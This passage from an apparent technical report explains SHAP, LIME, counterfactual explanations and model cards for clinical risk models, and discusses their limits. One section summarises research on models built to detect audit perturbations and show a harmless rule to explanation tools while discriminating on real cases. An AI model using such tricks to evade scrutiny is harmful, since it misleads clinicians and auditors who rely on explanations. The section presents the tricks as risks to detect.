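SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and a baseline. The share of input i is:

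φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

To calculate SHAP values, we start with no inputs, add them one at a time, and note how much each changes the output. We repeat this for every possible order and average each input's changes. Lactate, blood pressure and age can be added in six orders. In three of them lactate enters before blood pressure and adds 10 points, and in the other three it enters afterwards and adds 30, so its SHAP value is 20. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it enters before lactate and 25 if it enters after, which averages 15. Age always adds 4. The three values sum to 39, which is the forecast of 44 minus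 the baseline of 5.

The procedure split the 20-point interaction equally between lactate and blood pressure. Lundberg and Lee defend this kind of division with a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the values sum to the forecast minus the baseline, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem concerns how to divide a forecast fairly among its inputs, and it provides no medical evidence that lactate and blood pressure matter equally to the interaction.

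SHAP values can also come from a LIME-style fit. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's formula return them, and called the method Kernel SHAP:

weight of a copy that keeps s inputs = (M − 1) ÷ [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M. With three inputs, every copy that keeps one or two of them has a weight of 1/3. The copies that keep none or all have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the patient's own forecast exactly. The coefficients are 20, 15 and 4, as in equal-weight LIME, but the constant is 5 instead of 0, so the total is 44%.

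### What "absent" means

Most models can't run without a lactate value, so SHAP software has to fill one in when the result is left out. The calculation above took it from a single reference patient with no risk factors. More often, the software uses a group of background patients. It keeps the patient's own values for the inputs that are present, takes the others from each background patient in turn, and averages the forecasts. The baseline is then the group's average forecast, and a different group gives the same patient different SHAP values.

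| Comparison | Baseline | Lactate | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient with no risk factors | 5% | +20 | +15 | +4 |
| All eight kinds of patient, equally common | 19.5% | +12.5 | +10 | +2 |
| 10% with high lactate, 10% with low blood pressure, half over 75 | 8.7% | +18.9 | +14.4 | +2 |

Each row adds up to 44%. The calculations for the groups in the last two rows assume that the inputs are independent. Age's contribution drops from 4 points to 2 because half of the comparison patients are also over 75. On a ward where everyone was over 75, it would be 0, even though the model would treat age the same way. A SHAP value therefore means little unless the display shows the baseline and who is in the comparison group. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical clinical case.

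When inputs are related, the result also depends on which patients supply the filled-in values. Suppose that 10% of all patients have low blood pressure, but 40% of those with high lactate do. The software keeps our patient's high lactate and age over 75 fixed and fills in the blood pressure. The average output is 21.5% if it draws from all patients and 29% if it draws only from those with high lactate. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way but used the first as an approximation. The first, called interventional SHAP, is now the common version, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026).

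### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that clears the alert

A counterfactual explanation does not divide up the forecast. It describes a nearby set of inputs that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed such statements for people affected by automated decisions, and set out the search as a minimisation over possible inputs x′:

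λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output far from the target, and the second penalises a large change from the real inputs x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance divides each change by that input's typical spread, the median absolute deviation, so that changes in different units can be compared. If the spread were 0.5 mmol/L for lactate and 10 mmHg for blood pressure, lowering lactate by 1 mmol/L would add as much to the distance as raising blood pressure by 20 mmHg. Adding up the scaled changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs.

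Suppose the alert threshold is 20% for the patient with the 44% forecast. Normal lactate would lower the forecast to 14%, and normal blood pressure would lower it to 19%, so either change would clear the alert. A younger age would lower it only to 40%, and age cannot be changed. Software that displays only the lactate change or only the blood pressure change omits an equally small change that would also clear the alert.

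Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, rewards sets whose members differ. For two counterfactuals, the diversity score is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + d)², where d in this example is the share of inputs on which they differ. "Normal lactate" and "normal blood pressure" differ on two of three inputs and score 0.64. "Normal lactate" and "normal lactate and a younger age" differ on one and score 0.44, so DiCE would favour the first pair. DiCE also gives no further reward for lowering the predicted risk once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, because aiming for a risk of zero would require needlessly large changes.

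Without limits, a counterfactual search can propose impossible values. In one demonstration in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a model of law students' grades coded race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The paper fixed this by restricting the search to 0 or 1. For a diabetes model with eight inputs, the search kept every value within the range of the training data. One resulting explanation was that a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. DiCE lets the user set a permitted range for each input or list the inputs that may change, so a hospital could rule out changes to age.

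A counterfactual has a clear advantage over LIME because it gives an actual output of the model instead of an approximation. But it depends on the alert threshold. At 15%, normal blood pressure would no longer clear this patient's alert, and at 12% the patient would need both normal lactate and normal blood pressure. Each hospital sets its own threshold for Epic's sepsis score, so identical patients could receive different explanations at different hospitals. An input can also affect the forecast without appearing in the explanation. Neither counterfactual at 20% mentions age, which adds 4 points to the forecast.

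### How to read a waterfall chart

Software often draws SHAP values as a waterfall chart. It starts at the baseline and adds one bar for each input, pointing up or down, until it reaches the patient's forecast. For the patient at 44%, with the 5% baseline, the steps are:

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 5% |
| High lactate | +20 | 25% |
| Low blood pressure | +15 | 40% |
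| Over 75 | +4 | 44% |

A running total on the chart can differ from the model's forecast for a patient with only the risk factors counted so far. The chart reaches 25% after lactate, but the model gives 15% to a patient whose only risk factor is high lactate. The length of a bar can also differ from the effect of changing that input. Lactate's bar is 20 points long, but a normal lactate would lower this patient's forecast by 30 points. The two match only for inputs that don't interact with others, such as age here.

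Padmanabhan and colleagues show a chart for one patient from their heart disease model. The type of chest pain lowers the predicted risk by 0.15, and the slope of the heart tracing raises it by 0.14. Together, all the bars lower the risk by about 0.19, or 19 percentage points. They also describe the risk as roughly 36% lower than average, which is the same gap expressed as a fraction of the average risk. A reader has to check which of these a display uses. Some charts use log-odds, a scale on which equal bars do not mean equal changes in probability. One extra unit raises a risk of 5% to about 12%, but a risk of 50% to 73%.

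Comparing several patients' SHAP bars can also mislead a doctor about how one patient's forecast would change with an input. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a heart disease model in which the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that the younger patient's forecast would rise with age. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age did increase with age among similar patients, yet the forecast fell when they raised one patient's age and changed nothing else. Changing age had also altered the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a plot for age alone does not show.

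The bars in a waterfall chart don't measure cause and effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a model that learned to give patients with asthma a lower risk of complications because these patients had received more aggressive care. A waterfall chart would correctly show asthma lowering the forecast, but a doctor who treated a patient less because of it would put the patient in danger. The bars also add up exactly even when the forecast is wrong.

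A list of "contributing factors" usually holds less information than the chart. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a flu forecast shows sneezing and headache in green as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue in red as evidence against it. If a list omits the direction or the baseline, the reader can't recover them. Lists also tend to show only the top few entries. In a model with 66 inputs, a list of the top five leaves out 61. If each of those added 0.3 points, together they would add about 18, nearly as much as lactate in the example. A useful list would include a line for the combined effect of everything it leaves out.

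### The cost of computation

LIME runs quickly on ordinary patient data. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed copies of the input to explain a forecast from a model of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one forecast from a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

An exact SHAP calculation is much harder because the number of possible sets S doubles with every added input. Three inputs have 8 sets, and 66 have about 7 × 10¹⁹. A random sample of orders of the inputs can be used to estimate the result. With ten orders and 100 background patients, a 66-input model needs roughly 67,000 runs to explain one forecast. Kernel SHAP samples sets of inputs rather than orders, and usually needs fewer runs for the same accuracy. Both approaches work on a closed model if the hospital can submit altered inputs.

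For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP avoids the problem by using the trees' branches. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a worst-case running time proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of end points (leaves) per tree and D the depth. The earlier exact method took time proportional to T × L × M × 2ᴹ, where M is the number of inputs. For a model with 66 inputs and 500 trees, each with 32 leaves and a depth of five, that is about 400,000 basic steps with Tree SHAP and 8 × 10²⁵ with the earlier method. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the running time further.

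But Tree SHAP has to read the model's trees, so a hospital can't run it if the vendor keeps them secret. It also comes in two versions. One fills in absent inputs from a reference group, and the other uses the proportions of training patients that went down each branch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two give different values whenever inputs are correlated, as they usually are in patients.

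For neural networks, Deep SHAP calculates contributions for small components of the network and passes them backwards from the output to the inputs. The method is fast, but it is approximate because it treats curved responses as straight lines. For complex networks, the results are not guaranteed to be close to the true Shapley values.

### How clinical papers use these methods

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults with sepsis in intensive care, and 64 of them reported an explanation method. SHAP was the most common, probably in part because 44 of the studies relied mainly on boosted models. These are usually built from decision trees, for which Tree SHAP is fast.

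Other fields use explanations less. The table also includes reviews of palliative care (*Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026), surgery (*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026), lifestyle data (*Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*) and kidney disease (*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*).

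| Review | Studies | With an explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Mazza and colleagues | 75 | 64 (85%) |
| Zaidi and colleagues | 121 | 61 (50%) |
| *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 65 | 22 (34%) |
| Dong and colleagues | 190 | 56 (29%) |
| *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* | 169 | 16 (9%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The surgical review covers papers up to June 2023, and the palliative-care review also counts models simple enough to read directly.

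Most of these explanations describe a whole group of patients. Researchers calculate SHAP values for every patient, ignore the signs, and rank the inputs by their average size. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) did this to compare several kinds of model. Yan and colleagues used SHAP values to improve their falls model and found they could drop 22 of its 58 predictors with almost no loss of accuracy. Such rankings help the people who build models, but a doctor can't use them to learn why one patient's forecast is high. Mazza and colleagues found few sepsis studies that connected explanations to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or what clinicians did.

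Some papers include charts for individual patients. *Effectiveness of radiotherapy or chemoradiotherapy in older patients* used Tree SHAP to produce a chart of the whole group and waterfall charts for single patients. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* produced a waterfall chart for every lung cancer patient in its test set.

Of the 22 studies in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* that used an explanation method, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* applied LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together. For the counterfactuals, it used DiCE to look for changes in blood markers that would switch the prediction from cirrhosis to healthy donor, and limited how far each marker could move.

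## When does a sensitivity analysis mislead?

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual software can run without error and still give a doctor a false idea of how a model works. One reason is that these tools test the model on altered copies of a patient's record, which may describe patients who could not exist.

### Impossible patients

If a patient's values are related, changing some but not others can produce a combination that no patient has. Diastolic blood pressure cannot exceed systolic pressure, but when software shuffles diastolic values among patients, someone with a reading of 85/50 may end up with 85/110. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give examples from other kinds of data, such as children who have retired and people who finished high school before they were born. A model will produce a forecast for such cases,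 but nothing in its training data constrains that forecast. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in absent inputs without regard to the patient's other values.

Suppose that half of all patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. Three invented models forecast 40% for the first group and 10% for the second, and differ only on combinations that never occur. The table gives each model's SHAP values for a patient with both risk factors, using all patients as the comparison group, which gives a baseline of 25%.

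| Model | Forecast for high lactate, normal blood pressure | Forecast for normal lactate, low blood pressure | SHAP value of lactate | SHAP value of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | +15 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 40% | 0 | +15 |
| C | 90% | 10% | +27.5 | −12.5 |

No test on real patients could distinguish these models, yet their SHAP charts look completely different. In model C, low blood pressure appears to protect the patient. Real inputs are rarely this closely related, but the closer the relationship, the fewer unusual combinations of inputs the model has seen in training.

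Permutation importance has the same weakness. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) tests it on a problem with a known answer, where the outcome depends on a weighted sum of ten inputs, two of them correlated. The paper concludes that shuffling misleads when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. A flexible model's predictions can be erratic where it has no data, whereas a linear model's continue in a straight line.

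Testers can restrict the perturbations to plausible ones. They might shuffle lactate only among patients with similar blood pressure, or move each patient's lactate by a small step and add up the changes, a method called accumulated local effects. In simulations, Borgonovo and colleagues found that restricted methods were much better at identifying the inputs that mattered. But restriction also changes what the result means. In the example above, shuffling lactate among patients with the same blood pressure would change nothing, so lactate would appear to have no importance even in model A, which uses no other input. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that shuffling within such groups can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs. This kind of shuffling measures what lactate adds to the information in the other inputs, but a hospital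 with a faulty lactate analyser needs to know how heavily the model uses lactate.

### Why an attribution is a poor guide to what happens next

In the three-input model, lactate's SHAP value of 20 has the right direction but understates the 30-point fall that a normal lactate would bring. A SHAP value can have the wrong direction even in a model with only one input.

A hypothetical model forecasts risk from body temperature alone. Its forecast is 10% at 37°C and rises in either direction, because fever and hypothermia are both dangerous. The average forecast is 15%. A patient at 34°C has a forecast of 40%, so temperature has a SHAP value of +25. A doctor might infer from the positive value that a higher temperature would raise the forecast, but warming the patient would lower it. Another patient, at 38.5°C, has a forecast of 15%. The SHAP value is zero, although another half a degree would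 raise the forecast.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method with two properties: the attributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline, and if a model has no interactions between inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own part of the formula. For any attribution, such as +20, and any way the forecast might respond to small changes in the input, the proof constructs a model that has both. So when an input has a SHAP value of +20, a small increase in that input could raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged.

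It follows that nobody can reliably tell a rising forecast from a falling one by looking at the attribution alone. For any rule that tries to do so,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each is the rule's worst result over all the models under consideration. Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1.

The theorem applies only when the input can take many values, the comparison group includes people outside the range of interest, and the class of possible models, such as neural networks, is flexible enough to include functions made of several straight pieces. It does not apply to linear models, where SHAP gives the right direction. As stated, it also does not cover boosted trees like Epic's second sepsis model, whose forecasts move in steps. It is a worst-case result, and the models that developers train might behave better.

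Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because it examines the model's behaviour near the case in question, but it often failed too. The data concerned things like wine, credit and the age of shellfish, and none came from patients, so the experiments cannot show how often SHAP misleads on a ward.

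The remedy is to change the input and run the model again. If the tester knows a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, they can calculate how many runs a test needs. In one example, the tester looks for an output change of more than 1% when inputs vary by 5%. When ten inputs vary together, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of finding such a change. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single input. For a doctor who wants to know what a normal lactate would do to a forecast, this what-if test takes less computation and is more reliable than a SHAP chart.

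### Similar patients, different explanations

Tree-based models have cut-offs, and an explanation can change abruptly when a patient crosses one. Suppose the three-input model counts lactate as high above 2.0 mmol/L. Two patients over 75 have the same low blood pressure, but their lactates are 1.9 and 2.1, a gap that could be measurement error. The model forecasts 14% for the first and 44% for the second. With a patient who has no risk factors as the baseline, the SHAP value for blood pressure is 5 for the first and 15 for the second, although their blood pressures are identical.

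A model with many deep trees has many such cut-offs. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained 100 trees of unlimited depth on heart disease data and compared one patient with the 50 most similar. Even among patients of nearly the same age, age had a positive SHAP value for some and a negative one for others. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. A small change decides whether an alert goes off for these patients, and a clinician may most want an explanation for them.

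LIME's explanation for a single patient can also change from run to run, because LIME usually draws its perturbed copies at random. Using more copies reduces that variation but does not remove jumps in the model's own output.

If explanations can change this quickly, one patient's explanation may reveal little about how the model treats other patients. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define when an explanation is informative. Suppose a doctor knows what type of model the hospital uses and has seen one patient's forecast. Many models of that type would give this patient the same forecast but differ in their forecasts for other patients. An explanation is informative if it lets the doctor rule out some of the possible patterns of forecasts for other patients. It is uninformative if, for practically any group of other patients,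 every pattern that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each patient in the group on a separate tiny branch with any forecast, and its other branches can still be set to produce the required SHAP values. This holds for any finite number of patients, so SHAP charts for a thousand patients wouldn't help. If the depth is limited, the tree eventually runs out of branches as more patients are added, and SHAP becomes informative.

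A counterfactual is informative if the software guarantees that it is the nearest one, because every set of inputs closer to the patient's must then fall on the patient's side of the alert threshold. Practical search software doesn't guarantee this, so the counterfactual it finds may be a single point where the alert clears, surrounded by points where it doesn't.

These proofs are about what a doctor can exclude with certainty. They do not show that SHAP is usually wrong, and the paper accepts it as a useful aid for exploring data or debugging code. But an explanation can be informative and still be nearly useless. For example, a boosted model with 500 trees of depth five is equivalent to a single tree with up to 2,500 levels, so knowing that its depth is limited rules out very little. A SHAP chart gives a doctor no evidence that the model behaves smoothly around this particular patient.

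### When methods disagree

The same forecast can have several explanations, because LIME's depend on how quickly it discounts distant copies and SHAP's depend on its comparison group. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices matter to users of explainable AI (XAI). It compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent inputs. Only some pairs of versions ranked the inputs similarly. The version that produced the shortest, most selective explanations was also the most sensitive to small changes in the case.

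Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, then carried out 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, one on fraud and the others on credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw the model's score, sometimes with a bar chart and short written reasons, and judged whether the case was risky. The display looked the same whichever Shapley version supplied the numbers.

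No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and each difference could have been due to chance, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. However, three versions raised the odds of a more confident answer by about 50% to 60%. Standard technical scores for explanations, such as how selective they are or how well they identify the inputs the model depends on, did not predict which ones people would find clear. A developer who picks an explanation method by these scores therefore has little idea how users will respond to it. The participants were not clinicians, so the size of these effects may differ in a hospital.

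In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia about this disagreement. The model they discussed warns up to eight hours before a patient's early warning score triggers. Each participant saw two cases, and for each case two methods listed the three main factors behind the forecast. In one case, the first method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm as the top factor, while the second method did not list it. In the other case, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

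The disagreement did not worry most participants as long as the alert was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same clinical decision. But three participants thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that seeing information out of context was enough to reduce their certainty.

Their tolerance makes sense if an explanation only prompts a bedside check. But both forecasts in the study were correct, and a clinician who receives a real alert does not know whether it is correct. The interviews also recorded opinions about a prototype rather than decisions about patients. Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". But a method can fit a doctor's view of the patient and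 still misdescribe the model. If the model raised the alert for a bad reason, a plausible list of reasons may be less accurate than an implausible one.

### Models built to look harmless

*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, a 2020 paper by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and three colleagues, showed that a developer could exploit unrealistic perturbations to hide what a model does. The paper described a model that made openly discriminatory decisions on cases that looked real but switched to a harmless rule on cases that looked like perturbed copies. LIME and SHAP explanations are based mostly on the model's output for perturbed copies, so they could feature the harmless rule and play down the discriminatory one. The researchers demonstrated this with data on crime and credit.

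Later work found that developers can also manipulate counterfactuals, and can train a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. A provider can mislead clinicians without tampering with the model, by choosing whichever method or comparison group gives the most reassuring chart.

This matters most when the vendor makes the model and supplies the explanations. A hospital with its own access to the model could test it on altered inputs that still resemble real patients, which would be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary cases. It could also compare forecasts for pairs of real patients whose records differ in only one respect. Neither check is conclusive, and the 2025 paper by Günther and colleagues cites research showing that outsiders have difficulty auditing such explanations afterwards.

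### The model's response is not the patient's

An accurate, stable explanation of a model can still mislead a doctor who reads it as advice about treatment. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians reviewed explanations from a heart disease model, including statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The physicians gave these statements an average of 4.2 out of 5 and, in one comment, praised them as actionable guidance for counselling patients. But the 15% is a change in the model's forecast, and clinical trials are needed to measure how much a patient would gain from a statin or a new diet. A safer wording would be "the model forecasts a 15% lower risk for an otherwise identical patient whose cholesterol is 40 mg/dL lower".

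A model can rely on an input because it reflects a disease, a treatment or the hospital's habits. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a scoping review, describes a model for a severe form of gallbladder inflammation in which SHAP identified low potassium or sodium as important. Low potassium or sodium was present in 87.7% of patients with the severe form and 48.1% of the others. The review cautions that the link may reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment or the timing of the blood test. The SHAP value is not evidence that correcting a patient's potassium would prevent gangrene, though doing so might be good care for other reasons.

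Sometimes the fact that somebody ordered a test is itself informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018) examined 272 laboratory tests and found that, for 233 of them, the presence of an order was associated with the patient's survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains why timing is so informative. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried about the patient.

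A model trained on such records can learn from clinicians' concern as well as from patients' test results. Leaving out the order times may not prevent this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers filled in missing results with estimates, but the model still had partial access to information about which tests staff had ordered. If "lactate" then has a long bar on a SHAP chart, some of that length may come from a nurse's decision to send the sample. The forecast would then partly reflect the staff's own concern while appearing to be new evidence. If the hospital began to measure lactate in everyone, an order would no longer signal concern, and the model could become less accurate even though neither its code nor the patients had changed.

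### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues respond to several of these failures with explanation cards. The provider of an explanation runs extra tests around the patient and states which conclusions the explanation supports. Their medical example is for a doctor who wants to understand a heart disease model's output for one patient. The card has these parts:

1. **The result.** The card states that the model classifies the patient as sick, with a score of 0.565. It explains that any score above zero means "sick" and that higher scores mean greater certainty.
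2. **The local region.** The card lists the range of patients to whom the rest of it applies, which the software sets by finding the 50 patients most similar to this one. Here they are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 mmHg and cholesterol of 157 to 325 mg/dl, along with limits on several other inputs.
3. **The SHAP values.** Each input has its own plot. A red dot marks this patient's SHAP value and blue dots mark those of the 50 neighbours. If the blue dots at similar ages are widely scattered, the patient's own value for age is not typical.
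4. **The trend.** A blue line through the dots estimates how the input affects the score in this region.
5. **The error bounds.** The software changes the input for each of the neighbours, reruns the model, and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest resulting changes. These are the ICE curves from an earlier section, shifted to start at each neighbour's SHAP value.
6. **The reading instruction.** A sentence states whether the plot roughly reflects how the input affects the prediction. If the dotted lines are far apart, the doctor should not read it that way.

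The error bounds are the most useful addition. On a card for the three-input model, with a risk-free patient as the baseline, the dotted lines for age would coincide, because being over 75 always adds 4 points. For high lactate, the lines would be at 10 and 30, which would show the doctor that lactate's effect depends on something else. In the heart disease example, the same boosted-tree model produced narrow bounds for age around one patient and very wide ones around another, so a general statement that SHAP is reliable for this model would have been wrong for some patients.

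Stability information also makes SHAP informative in the technical sense, but the requirement is weak. If a patient's forecast is 44%, the SHAP values of similar patients only have to vary by less than 56 points in total, because a doctor can then rule out a forecast of 100% for any of them. A card that barely met this condition would be of no practical use, so the doctor still has to look at how far apart the lines are.

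The cards leave other problems unsolved. A region that runs from age 29 to 62 is broad, and the dotted lines cover only the 50 neighbours, not every patient who might fall within it. Changing one input at a time can still describe a patient who could not exist. The provider makes the card, so a dishonest provider could manipulate it too. The plots also don't show what treatment would do. The paper assumes that the doctor wants to decide whether to trust the model's output, not to learn about real-world causes, but doctors may not separate these two questions.

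A full card would also be long. A model with 66 inputs would need 66 plots, and testing ten values of each input on 50 neighbours would take 33,000 model runs, plus those for the SHAP values. Such a card could suit a hospital's technical staff or a physician reviewing a disputed case, but not a nurse answering an alert. Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on clinicians. The doctor in their example is hypothetical, and they leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

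## What does a model card for clinicians contain?

A model card describes the model as a whole, unlike an explanation card, which covers one patient's forecast. The developer writes a model card for each version, so clinicians can read it before the first alert arrives.

### From datasheets to Model Facts

The idea comes from electronics, where even the simplest component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data used to train models. Such a datasheet records why and how the data were collected, what they contain and what they are suitable for.

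*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. Its card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. "Factors" are the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that might affect the model's accuracy. Developers report results for each group and for combinations of groups, because a model can work well for women and for old people but badly for old women. The paper's two sample cards are for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Its list of readers includes developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model and people affected by one, but not professionals who have to act on a model's output at work.

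A team at Duke University's health system built a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They wanted it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. The medical version of the model card began when someone at a planning meeting asked whether the model could also help choose patients for intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* explains why that would be dangerous. The model predicts death at any point in the stay, and some patients survive because they receive life-saving treatment. A patient could therefore have a low score because intensive care had saved similar patients. In its one-page fact sheet, the team warns staff not to use the score to prioritise intensive care admissions or to limit care.

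*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) turned the fact sheet into a general format called Model Facts. The first label was for Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. Like the label on a medicine, it has sections for directions and warnings. It also has a summary, an explanation of how the model calculates risk, and the model's test results. The label warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own label with local results, and a committee like the ones that oversee medicines to approve it. They say the layout needs rigorous testing before anyone adopts it.

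The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes a second version of the label, which adds fields for the 31 source attributes in United States certification rules.

### The 31 source attributes

The attributes come from a 2024 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software. From 2025 the rule required developers of certified software to provide the attributes for any predictive tool they supplied with it. The rule did not apply to models that a hospital built itself or bought separately. Regulators later dropped the requirement. ONC's guide for developers (2024) sorts the attributes under nine headings.

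| Question | What the developer describes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it, and what does it produce? | Developer and contact details; funding; the output value; the type of output | 4 |
| What is it for? | Intended use, patients and users; whether it informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | 4 |
| When is it unsuitable? | Situations that call for caution; known risks and limits | 2 |
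| What was it trained on? | Rules for including patients; use of certain personal variables as inputs; how representative the patients were; relevance to the intended setting | 4 |
| How did the developer address fairness? | Approach to fair output; steps to reduce bias | 2 |
| Who tested it elsewhere? | Setting; tester; patients; method | 4 |
| How well did it perform? | Validity and fairness on data from the training source, and again on outside data; studies of its effect on patients | 5 |
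| How is it monitored? | Methods for checking validity and fairness over time; local results for each | 4 |
| How is it updated? | Schedule for updates; frequency of corrections | 2 |

Nine of the 31 cover outside tests, local results and effects on patients, and for these a developer could state that the information was not available. ONC also did not require particular measures or set minimum scores. One developer could report validity as an AUROC and another as sensitivity, which would make their tools hard to compare.

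The list requires little detail about inputs. Developers must disclose the use of nine kinds of variable: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status assessments. The developer of the three-input model from earlier sections would have to disclose age but could leave out lactate and blood pressure, which influence the forecast far more. The list also has no separate attribute for the alert threshold or the treatment of missing values. A card for clinicians needs more detail on these points.

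### Inputs

For each input, a useful card gives the unit, the time window and what the model does when the value is missing.

Units matter because hospitals record the same test differently. A lactate of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If a hospital sends results in mg/dL to a model that expects mmol/L, a healthy patient's result of 9 will look like a life-threatening one.

The time window determines how quickly the forecast responds to a change in the patient. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.5 mmol/L at midnight and 1.5 at noon. A model that uses the latest result will switch to 1.5 at noon, but one that uses the highest result of the past 24 hours will keep using 4.5 until the next midnight. A doctor who doesn't know which rule applies could mistake an old result for a continuing problem.

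When a value is missing, the model might carry forward an old result, fill in a typical one, treat "not measured" as information or produce no forecast. If it fills in a normal lactate, a low forecast is weak reassurance about a patient whose lactate nobody has measured. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fields that do not exist in a given setting from fields that exist but that staff left empty. Lactate is the first kind on a ward that never measures it, and the second kind on a ward that measures it only in patients who worry the staff.

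Inputs can also have quality requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has published a sample card for an invented heart-screening tool that requires a ten-second, 12-lead heart tracing from one of four compatible machines. If the quality of a tracing is too low, the software displays an error message instead of a result.

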